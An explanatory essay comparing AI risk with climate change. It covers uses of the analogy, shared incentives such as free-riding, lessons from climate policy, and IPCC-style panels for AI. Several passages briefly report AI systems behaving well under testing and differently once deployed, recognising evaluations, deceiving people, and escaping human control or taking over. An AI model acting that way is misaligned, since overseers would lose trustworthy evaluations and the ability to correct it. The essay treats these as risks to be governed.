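# Comparing AI risk to climate change: what the analogy explains and what it costs

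## What does it mean to compare AI risk with climate change?

The climate analogy is any argument that uses climate change as a model for understanding or handling the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2023, for example, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that the dangers of AI deserved the same seriousness as "other major global challenges, like climate change". He said that governments had taken too long to coordinate a response to warming and must not repeat that delay with AI. Dan Milmo's *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023) reported the remarks a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

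Hassabis also told The Guardian that oversight could start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research for governments. Later he wanted an international AI safety laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre CERN, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He cautioned that none of these precedents was "directly applicable" to AI.

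### Four uses of the comparison

A reader could accept half of what Hassabis said and reject the rest, because people put the comparison to at least four different uses.

Some people use climate institutions as a model for AI. A week before the interview, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called for an IPCC-style panel on AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended that the UN publish periodic scientific reports on AI with deep involvement from member states, which they argued can give scientific conclusions political legitimacy. This comparison requires only that governments need a common account of the evidence in both cases. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the IPCC's social function as "creating a shared basis of reality". Such a panel may suit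 AI even if AI and warming have little else in common. Hassabis has since turned to a different model. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) mentions neither climate change nor the IPCC, and proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers under federal supervision.

Climate change also offers a precedent for experts who see a danger before the public does and try to make others listen. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, noticed the same kinds of people in both debates, including "doomers" who expect some kind of apocalypse, and the same talk of a point of no return. Using the comparison this way relies on the credibility of climate science, so its strength depends largely on whether AI experts agree nearly as much as climate scientists do. The precedent is also partly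 discouraging, since *Notes from the other existential risk* describes climate advocates who spent years on better graphs and IPCC reports in the hope that facts would persuade people.

Climate change also serves as a model of a shared problem. In what economists call a collective-action problem, everyone would gain from restraint, but each actor gains by leaving it to others. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. An AI company that holds back a model for another three months of testing may lose customers to a rival, while the whole world shares any safety gained from the delay. Speakers can draw hope or despair from this parallel, and Hassabis has done both. In February 2025, the week the United States and Britain refused to sign the communiqué of the Paris AI summit, he told Axios (2025) that international rules seemed very hard to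 achieve: "Just look at climate. There seems to be less cooperation."

Finally, people use climate change to convey how serious AI risk is. "As seriously as the climate crisis" is a claim about priority, and it can be true even if the two dangers have different causes. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which Hassabis signed in May 2023, instead compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. Journalists do pair AI with climate change. For example, the standfirst of The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) described both as human-caused and frightening.

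Comparing AI risk to climate change conveys seriousness only to people who think climate change is serious. *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), a guest post on the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That?, argues that national interests push governments beyond the scientific assessments in opposite directions, towards alarm on climate and towards dismissal on AI. For a reader who shares that view, "as serious as climate change" is a weak warning about AI.

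### The two dangers in outline

Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas is the main cause of present warming. Land and oceans absorb roughly half of each year's emissions, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, so the gas accumulates. Warming depends on the total emitted over time, and the IPCC's central estimate is about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world now emits around 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds a little under 0.02°C, so no single year decides the outcome. Temperatures keep rising until net emissions fall to about zero. China is the largest emitter today and the United States has emitted the most since industrialization, but emissions come from power stations, steelworks, cars, boilers and farms around the world.

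AI risk originates with far fewer actors than climate change does. Frontier developers are the few organizations that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group has no fixed boundary. Hassabis proposed that a standards body set thresholds on a series of tests. Any model above them would count as "Frontier-class", and models from start-ups or universities that fell below them would be exempt from review.

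The phrase "AI catastrophe" covers several different kinds of event. In cases of misuse, a person who intends harm uses an AI system's skill to do it, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. In cases of lost control, the system itself acts against the wishes of the people who run it. This could happen because developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding the outputs they want, and can only imperfectly check what it has learned to pursue. A model could therefore behave well in tests but differently once it had access to money, computers and copies of itself. AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

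These worries have reached official bodies. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Pakistan Today's *UN panel warns AI could pose catastrophic risks* (2026) listed deceptive behaviour by AI systems, weak oversight and growing misuse among the panel's concerns. Dahlgren cites two estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are. Jonas Vollmer puts the chance that AI kills humanity and creates a world run by AI systems at 20%, and Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40%. Both figures are personal judgements, and nobody has a ratio for AI like the 0.45°C one for climate change.

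### How an analogy works

An analogy has a source case, which the audience knows, and a target case, which it knows less well. The speaker points to features that the two cases share and invites the audience to infer that they share a further one. The argument about free-riding, for example, starts from two features of climate change: greenhouse gases harm everyone wherever they are emitted, and whoever cuts them bears the cost. Countries therefore leave the effort to one another, and voluntary pledges fall short. Someone who finds the same two features in AI development may infer that voluntary pledges will fall short there too. That inference is good if those features are what undermine the climate pledges, but not if the cause is something peculiar to fossil fuels, such as the expense of replacing every boiler and blast furnace.

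Critics can deny that the source case supports the conclusion, deny that the two cases are similar enough, or dispute the conclusion directly, as *Analogy bank for AI safety* sets out. In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett objects more generally that people offer analogies as illustrations, but then they or their listeners treat them as arguments. He argues that this leaves the impression that a specific, credible model of AI lies behind the analogy, when often none does.

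An analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that the comparison often serves purposes that do not depend on close similarity: borrowing concepts, learning from failures, or making ambitious proposals discussable. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. Defenders of the climate analogy can make the same argument, as long as they spell out how AI risk and climate change differ.

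A speaker who compares AI risk to climate change cannot control which features of climate change the audience will think of. People already know a lot about the subject, including the slow pace, the party quarrels, the decades of summits and the advice to fly less, and the comparison can bring any of this to mind. In 2023, for example, readers of the technology site Slashdot commented on *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, a summary of the Hassabis interview. One asked whether the comparison meant "largely ignored and actively campaigned against by the people most responsible for it". Another complained of billions wasted on green initiatives. A third thought that climate change was an existential threat and AI was not, and part of the discussion drifted into the cost of British nuclear power stations. Hassabis had not mentioned obstruction by industry, the price of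 green policies or nuclear power stations. A few dozen self-selected commenters cannot show how common such reactions are.

### Where climate fits and where it does not

Writers have compared AI to many things besides climate change, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear fission, the human brain, the neocortex (the brain's outer layer, to which AI would add another) and the arrival of aliens. Each comparison suits a different point. Electricity, for example, helps explain how AI could spread through every industry, but not how it could follow goals of its own.

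Among these comparisons, climate change has real strengths. Human activity around the world drives both problems, and feedbacks make both difficult to forecast. Warming changes the odds of floods and heatwaves more than it determines any particular one, and the spread of AI through society similarly creates more opportunities for accidents and attacks. Both problems involve the free-riding already described and very large companies with money at stake, fossil fuel producers in one case and chipmakers and technology groups in the other. In both debates, some people fear for the survival of humanity.

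The differences are at least as large as the similarities. Climate scientists firmly agree that humans are warming the planet, while AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Climate research, led by independent academics and public agencies, covers a planetary system. AI research is mostly about individual models, much of it is done inside the companies that sell them, and far fewer people monitor AI's effects on society as a whole. Climate assessments run to 2100, while national AI strategies seldom look more than ten years ahead, and AI itself changes within a few years. Much of climate politics is about living within limits, while Hassabis looks forward to a time when resources no longer limit human progress.

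Two of the similarities, free-riding and corporate money, concern incentives, while most of the differences concern evidence and time. Climate change is therefore a better guide to why governments and companies fail to hold back than to how much time they have or how they would know they were in trouble.

Climate change is prominent in speeches, but it is not among the 55 analogies in the widest survey of the field, Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023). The review sorts analogies into five groups, according to whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side-effects it has. The nearest entries treat AI as an environmental pollutant, because of its supply chain and energy use, and as a driver of catastrophic risk. The climate comparison enters indirectly, through proposals for institutions. Maas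 argues that when people propose an IPCC, an IAEA or a CERN for AI, they often tacitly compare AI with whatever that organization deals with, and that the comparison affects which problems seem to need global governance and whether a new body seems feasible. For example, proposing an IPCC for AI can suggest that AI is a phenomenon for scientists to observe and summarize, while proposing an IAEA can suggest that it is a dangerous material for inspectors to count.

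### Communicative cost

A comparison has a communicative cost if it gives listeners a false belief, makes them stop listening or weakens their response, whatever its merits as analysis. One listener may wrongly conclude that AI could do serious harm only after decades. Another may stop listening at the word "climate". A third may accept the danger but group it with other problems that summits never solve, and do nothing.

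This can happen even when the speaker has made no mistake. Suppose an economist tells a town meeting that AI, like climate change, is a collective-action problem. The claim is defensible as a statement about incentives, and in a seminar the economist would add that AI involves far fewer actors and a different timetable. Without those qualifications, some listeners may reasonably infer that nothing can happen until nearly 200 countries sign a treaty, or that the remedy is for each of them to use chatbots less. The economist chose one feature to compare, and the audience filled in the others from what it knew about climate change. Maas warns that in policymaking an analogy can miss a key trait of a technology or attribute to it traits that it lacks, and that choosing one comparison hides the others that were available.

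An experiment on crime that Maas cites suggests that a comparison can have a modest effect on people's opinions. In that 2011 study, participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on policies resembling public health. A majority in both groups still chose law and order, though by a smaller margin in the "virus" group. People already have views about crime. They may have fewer about AI, so a comparison could influence them more, for good or ill.

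To find out whether the climate analogy harms communication about AI risk, a researcher would have to give one group a warning about AI that mentions climate change, give another group the same warning without it, and compare what the two groups believe and what they would support. Philosophical arguments for or against the analogy, however good, cannot show whether it does this harm.

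## What do defenders of the comparison think climate experience teaches?

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has worked on climate policy since 1989. According to his curriculum vitae (2026), he helped negotiate the 1992 UN climate convention and draft the IPCC's first assessment report. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025), he and K. Arden Rowell of the University of Illinois drew lessons from the history of climate policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. They then discussed emerging technologies in general in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026).

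Rowell and Wiener name four features that make such technologies hard to regulate. Regulators know little at the start, the technology keeps changing, its best and worst outcomes may be extreme, and people may respond to the rules in ways that defeat them.

For the first two features they recommend adaptive regulation as the default. A regulator sets a rule based on what it knows, collects evidence on how the rule works, and revises it at regular reviews. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments similarly submit new pledges every five years. An AI regulator could set a threshold for mandatory testing and review it regularly, but more often than every five years. A five-year cycle that began in late 2021 would have started before ChatGPT existed and would only now be reaching its first review.

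Adaptive regulation also assumes that early mistakes are survivable, so Rowell and Wiener treat extreme outcomes separately. They want regulators to specify the extreme outcome, then work through scenarios for it, before any sign of it appears. Climate policy is a poor example here. *Existential Change* argues that the Paris Agreement drew scientists' attention to its own temperature goal and left extreme warming under-studied.

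Rowell and Wiener call the fourth feature "reactive" risk, and give circumvention and backlash as examples. Climate policy has provoked plenty of both. An AI developer could likewise circumvent a rule, for instance by splitting a large training run into pieces that each fall below a legal threshold. But Rowell and Wiener say that the technology itself may also react, which has no precedent in climate policy. Unlike a melting glacier, an AI system may behave differently when someone is testing it. They conclude that regulators should prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it.

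### Acting before the evidence is in

Climate diplomacy started well before the science was settled. In *After Paris* (2025), Jared Perlo traces it from a UN conference in Stockholm in 1972 to the Rio summit of 1992 and the first annual climate conference, in Berlin in 1995. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, told the Berlin meeting that countries disagreed about the response but could not simply close their eyes. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets in 1997, but Perlo dates a very strong scientific consensus only to 2001. He likewise wants governments to open talks on binding AI agreements now, so that a draft is ready if severe risks become concrete.

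The economic argument for precaution also comes from climate policy. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, refers to Martin Weitzman's work on "fat tails". A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of an outcome shrinks only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Rare catastrophes can then account for most of the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives, for example, adds ten to the expected deaths, twice as many as a certain loss of five. An aggressive response can therefore make sense even if catastrophe is unlikely.

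For this argument to apply to AI, people need some basis for estimating the chance of extreme outcomes. Climate economists can start from physical estimates of how much the planet warms as carbon dioxide rises. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful. It points out that governments do not worry much about alien invasion. Precaution requires some reason to take AI risk more seriously than the risk of alien invasion, though not an exact probability.

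Some proposals make that dispute matter less by starting with cheap measures that do not need decades to work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that transparency rules help produce the missing evidence, so a government that waits for evidence before adopting them may never get it. *Radical Optionality* recommends building strong regulators early, with flexible powers and access to information. It contrasts this with the precautionary principle, because taxpayers would bear most of the cost and AI companies very little.

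The climate record is stronger evidence that governments can start early than that an early start restrains anyone. The Kyoto Protocol required no cuts from China. This caused a backlash in the United States, which never ratified the protocol. Perlo blames negotiators for misjudging what was politically acceptable in the US. The Paris Agreement came 21 conferences after the process began, and its emissions targets are not binding.

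### Lock-in, and damage that shows up late

A coal plant can run for 40 years, and during that time its owner, its workers and the town that taxes it have reasons to keep it open. This is an example of lock-in, where an early choice makes later ones more expensive. The feedback is also slow, because emissions do most of their damage long after the decision to build the plant.

Joel Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, expects something similar with AI. Export controls, industrial policy and record investment are now reshaping the supply of chips, and he thinks the rules made in the next two or three years will set the terms for a generation. If governments wait until a few firms hold even more of the capability, reform becomes politically harder. The mechanism differs somewhat from the climate one, since AI chips wear out or become obsolete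 within years, but customers and governments remain dependent on the firms, which gives the firms lasting political power.

AI has already produced a case of late feedback. The Conversation's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025), by three researchers at the University of Sydney, describes how Reddit users began making pornographic deepfakes in 2017. Attempts at regulation began only in 2019 and were too rigid for the uses that had developed by then. The researchers recommend a framework that, like the climate one, can follow risks as they spread from one system to another. They concede that climate governance has not yet proved able to cut emissions meaningfully, but they credit it with sustaining attention and giving countries a place to argue about responsibility.

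Christoph is more optimistic about what climate policy has achieved. In 2005 the European Union capped emissions from large polluters, issued permits and let firms trade them. It issued too many at first and the price crashed, but regulators tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%, helped by subsidies for renewable power. He proposes a similar cap on the computing power used for high-stakes training runs. Developers would save money by working on safety, because independent evaluators would decide how many permits each developer needs per unit of computing. A company with weak safeguards might need 1.5, and a careful one only 0.8.

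Christoph himself warns that computing power is not the same as harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide also has much the same effect whoever emits it, while developers get more capability from the same computing power each year as algorithms improve. A fixed cap on computing power would therefore gradually stop limiting capability.

Other defenders of the analogy take the opposite lesson from carbon markets. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, says that many trading schemes have too many loopholes to do much good. It attributes progress on climate to an untidy mix of efficiency standards, subsidies, rebates and research grants, and says AI safety will probably need a similar mix.

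### Adaptation

For years climate campaigners treated adaptation, such as sea walls and heat plans, as surrender. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate professional, quotes Al Gore saying in 1992 that faith in adaptation was "a kind of laziness". Gore had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation had started late and many of the places that needed it most were still short of money. Wiener and Felgenhauer, in *The Evolving International Climate Change Regime*, place adaptation between cutting emissions and a possible third strategy, "reflection". This would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and no climate agreement has adopted it.

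The AI version of climate adaptation is to make society less vulnerable, for instance by securing hospital software before criminals have models that can break into it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that controlling which systems are built becomes harder as more developers become able to build them, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. One of its examples of successful adaptation is the fall in pedestrian deaths in Britain, which was partly due to speed limits and safety campaigns.

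Adaptation suits AI harms that arrive in many small instances, such as fraud. Society gets practice as these harms grow, much as Britain had decades to learn to live with cars. Adaptation offers much less against AI takeover, because people would no longer be able to adapt afterward.

### What campaigners learned

The Second Thoughts essay mostly draws lessons about building organizations. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times what they did in 2023, and nobody could have written a workable plan for ending emissions. Over the following decades, campaigners built groups that knew the policy details and had the trust of politicians and their staff. When Congress was ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on clean energy in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, those groups had well-designed provisions to offer. AI campaigners can start building such groups before they agree on an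 agenda. The essay also recommends seeking small early victories, such as a law on watermarks for AI-generated content, and forming a broad alliance that includes both people worried about spam and people worried about extinction.

Dahlgren argues that this experience is relevant because AI safety and climate change both lack political will more than they lack technical solutions. But the advice depends heavily on how much time there is. The essay was written in 2023 on the assumption that the really serious AI risks lay in the middle and long run, whereas Resources now describes experts who think catastrophe is possible within several years. Organizations also cannot guarantee that their victories will last. *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* observes that policy is always reversible and major climate reversals have already happened. One came in 2025, when Congress cut back many of the 2022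 act's tax credits.

Climate campaigners had another advantage that AI campaigners may lack. Clean power became cheaper than coal in much of the world, so even people indifferent to warming had a reason to buy it. According to the Second Thoughts essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI, but AI safety measures should cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system.

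*Notes from the other existential risk* adds several mistakes to avoid, including letting people see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge when the science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The author sees the same habit in arguments over when AGI will arrive, and prefers preparations that make sense on any forecast. That is good advice for harms that grow gradually, such as job losses or fraud, but loss of control may have a real cliff edge, and we don't know where it is.

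The author also thinks climate campaigners misjudged China, which resisted binding targets for years but now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The author concludes that AI campaigners should not rule China out as a partner. This lesson only partly applies to AI. Chinese solar panels helped China's industry while cutting other countries' emissions, but a more capable Chinese model does not make anyone else's safer. Perlo adds that the climate dispute with China never involved national security rivalry of the kind now driving AI.

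Finally, climate campaigners expected too much from disasters. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to change on the scale of the problem. The author cites the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready for use, all at the same time. A 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, caused shock at first, but news coverage faded after people replied that it was only a test with the safeguards switched off. The author says AI policy has plenty of ideas but no broad movement yet. AI campaigners also cannot count on a series of survivable disasters to give them more chances, as floods do for climate campaigners.

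### A familiar model for an unfamiliar danger

Most people have no experience of a machine that resists control, so they cannot easily judge a warning about one. Climate change gives them a case in which experts described a harm before anyone could see it. In 1979, before the warming stood out from natural variation, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, which is still the IPCC's best estimate.

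In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interviewer sceptical of regulation made a similar point to David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who thinks the current path will more likely than not end humanity. The interviewer accepted strict controls on nuclear weapons because their danger is obvious, but did not find clever software obviously dangerous. But the interviewer noted that fossil fuels are not intuitively dangerous either, and climate advocates still persuaded much of the public to take the danger seriously.

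The climate precedent answers people who dismiss AI risk because they cannot see it, but not the interviewer's other complaint, that nobody had shown how the catastrophe would happen. Climate scientists could explain how carbon dioxide traps heat, and the precedent cannot supply an equivalent explanation for AI. The climate warning also came true, unlike the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

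### Lessons for specialists and slogans for the public

A legislator could put most of Rowell and Wiener's advice into an AI bill without mentioning climate change. Specialists can adopt only part of a lesson, such as the regular reviews without the five-year interval.

Resources writes that "AI is like climate change on steroids", and soon afterwards explains that the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some experts fear an AI catastrophe within years. People who see only the slogan miss this correction.

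The Second Thoughts essay draws on climate history throughout to advise AI campaigners. When speaking to the public, however, it recommends that they explain the key ideas about AI simply and repeat them patiently.

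## Would a body like the IPCC work for AI?

The IPCC is the most specific thing people have tried to borrow from climate policy for AI. Several groups have proposed or built an AI version since 2018. The IPCC's most unusual feature is that governments negotiate its main conclusions with the scientists, sentence by sentence, and the existing AI versions leave this out. Whether an "IPCC for AI" would work depends a good deal on whether that feature is a strength or a weakness.

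### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. De Pryck argues in *Governmental Approval* that governments take ownership of a report throughout the process, starting when they decide whether and when to produce it.

According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, work on a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts nominated by governments, observer organizations and the IPCC's Bureau draft an outline. The Bureau is a committee of scientists elected by the governments. After the meeting, the governments settle the scope, schedule and budget. Governments, observers and Bureau members also list possible authors. The Bureau chooses the authors, who are volunteers, from these lists, looking for a mix of disciplines and regions.

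IPCC authors write a first draft, and experts from around the world comment on it. Reviewers nominate themselves, and the IPCC accepts those with relevant expertise. The authors consider every comment and write a second draft, along with a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Both governments and experts comment on these. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The IPCC eventually publishes all the comments and replies. Authors give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use reports from governments and industry if they check the quality. They also state how confident they are in each key finding, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

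Governments then "accept" the full report, often thousands of pages long, as a balanced account, without debating its wording. They "approve" the summary line by line, by consensus, in a meeting with the authors. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes sessions that last a week and run through the night in the final days. Delegates argue over wording because the summary is the part that others quote. *The Politics of Approval* follows its sentences into ministers' speeches, news coverage and climate negotiations. Live Science explains that IPCC assessments present findings but make no recommendations, because the IPCC must be relevant to policy and neutral about it.

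An IPCC assessment cycle typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the Carnegie Endowment paper that recommended regular UN reports on AI. Governments can also fail to agree on a schedule. The IPCC chose authors for its seventh assessment in August 2025, but its members still have not agreed on when to publish it. Some want all three main reports in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others object that this would rush the authors and make the science fit a political timetable. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options, with publication dates from April 2028 to July 2029.

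The October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row that failed to settle the AR7 timetable. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that on 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027, so work can continue, but deferred the timetable again.

### The AI versions

In December 2018, Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. The United States initially resisted the plan. By its launch in June 2020, the project had become the Global Partnership on AI, with the United States as a member. The partnership ran its own research projects and did not try to assess the whole literature for governments. It grew to 28 countries and the European Union, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has since absorbed it.

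The next proposal was closer to an assessment body. Days before the Bletchley summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out principles for the IPCC-style panel that Suleyman and Eric Schmidt had already called for. Its seven authors also included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The panel would regularly evaluate AI's capabilities and risks, and how soon it might reach particular milestones. It would start as a pure fact-finding exercise and would have no power to regulate. The proposal was inspired by the IPCC but called for "independence from political interference", which is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments. It left funding and governance for later discussion, and nobody set up the panel in that form.

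Britain instead used the summit to commission a report on the science of advanced AI risks, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second edition in 2026. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on the interim draft and record disagreements, but Bengio had the final say over the text. Pouget and colleagues mention one brief dissent, from the Irish representative, who found the tone "excessively negative".

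The UN's version is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. The Secretary-General chose 40 people from over 2,600 applicants in more than 140 countries, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no country can have more than two. On 3 March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

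The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027. The panel describes the preliminary text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full. It warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist.

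| | IPCC | International Panel on AI Safety (proposal) | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Climate science, impacts and responses | AI capabilities and safety and security risks | Risks of advanced, general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| **Who chooses the experts** | The Bureau, from lists that governments, observers and Bureau members draw up | Left open | Britain gave the leading role to Bengio | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
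| **Who approves the text** | Governments, by consensus | Left open, but without political interference | The chair | The panel's members |
| **How often** | Every five to seven years, plus special reports | "Regularly" | About once a year | Once a year, plus short thematic briefs |
| **Policy recommendations** | No | No policymaking authority | No | No |

The ban on recommendations is the only rule the AI bodies adopted unchanged, but it is hard to follow. The UN panel says that investment in neglected languages and cultures is necessary, and it describes a UN-based forum for developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". A government that wants the UN to stay out of AI could fairly read these statements as recommendations.

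### Speed

A five-year cycle is as unsuitable for reports on AI as it is for reviews of AI rules. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles every four to seven months. At the slower rate, a system at the end of five years could handle tasks about 380 times as long as at the start. At the faster rate the figure is over 30,000. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. (The finding also lost precision as it travelled. The Express Tribune reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling, which is a much broader claim.)

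The IPCC's pace comes from its procedure, and other bodies can choose a faster one. The UN's scientific panel on AI first met in March and published in July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It saved time partly by relying on the International AI Safety Report, which it cites for several of its main points about testing and safeguards. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford white paper written while the UN was still negotiating the panel's rules, also proposed an annual report. Under its plan, four working groups would each publish their own report and a six-month update every year, with extra reports on urgent developments.

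Even a yearly report lags behind AI, because if the doubling time is four to seven months, the longest tasks AI can complete become three to eight times as long between editions. An annual panel is therefore a poor source on what the newest model can do, but a better one on problems that persist across models, such as weak safety tests. The UN panel reports, for instance, that models may recognize when they are being tested, and that a growing number of tests are so easy that they can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

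Pouget and colleagues proposed separating the two jobs because they feared that one body trying to do both would do neither well. The UN would run a broad process in cycles of several years, with governments closely involved, while independent scientists elsewhere would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. Instead, there are now two roughly annual reports, both controlled by scientists and with Bengio at or near the head, and nobody has set up the slower, government-led process.

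### Evidence that companies hold

Climate scientists can estimate a country's emissions even when its government withholds the figures. The United States failed to report its emissions to the UN in 2025, but Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO told Carbon Brief, for its *Q&A* on the American withdrawal, that outside groups can still "get pretty close" to the official carbon dioxide estimates. These groups rely on energy statistics, which Andrew worried might disappear too.

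Outsiders have no comparable way to estimate what an unreleased AI model can do. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. According to the UN panel, these companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts see mostly the test data that developers choose to share. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds they define themselves, so outside researchers may be unable to study the models that most need it.

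Proposals for an AI panel address this problem in several ways. Suleyman and colleagues would have the panel protect trade secrets so that companies felt comfortable sharing details. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, possibly the government AI safety institutes, collect companies' data and remove sensitive details before passing it on. Governments could encourage honest disclosure with reporting requirements or with "safe harbor" rules protecting companies that disclose. Morse and colleagues would bar anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee, but would allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. An industry council would also meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts.

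A scientific panel on AI would depend mostly on companies choosing to share information. They have some reason to cooperate, since a panel that knows little may assume the worst, but they can also choose what to show, and a panel with no legal powers cannot demand the rest. The UN panel points to one exception, an EU requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents. More laws like this would help a scientific panel more than any change in its membership.

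This objection is more serious than the one about speed, because a panel cannot solve it by reorganizing itself. A panel would still be useful, though, because its reports can state which questions nobody outside the companies can answer. The UN panel's preliminary report does this when it concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

### Governments and the text

If every government has to agree to every sentence, the most reluctant government has a lot of power. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. The temptation to compromise would be greater with AI, because governments with large AI industries would have commercial and military reasons to soften a sentence on loss of control, and the science is less settled, which would make it easier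 to do so.

The evidence from the IPCC suggests that government approval does less harm than the objection claims. Approval removes some material from the summaries, mostly on questions of blame, but leaves the science in the full reports unchanged. According to Inside Climate News, a study by Katharine Mach and colleagues found that government review generally made the summaries longer, with more explanation and examples. Text shrank mainly where the subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree. In 2014, for example, governments removed graphs of emissions by countries' income level from the summary on cutting emissions. The graphs stayed in the full report, which governments accept without editing.

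In return, governments take ownership of the findings. A minister who has agreed to a sentence cannot easily call it foreign propaganda in the next negotiation. Pouget and colleagues thought this justified a slow process. They warned that a purely scientific panel under the UN might dilute the material on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. The panel that the UN then created is fairly close to the one they described.

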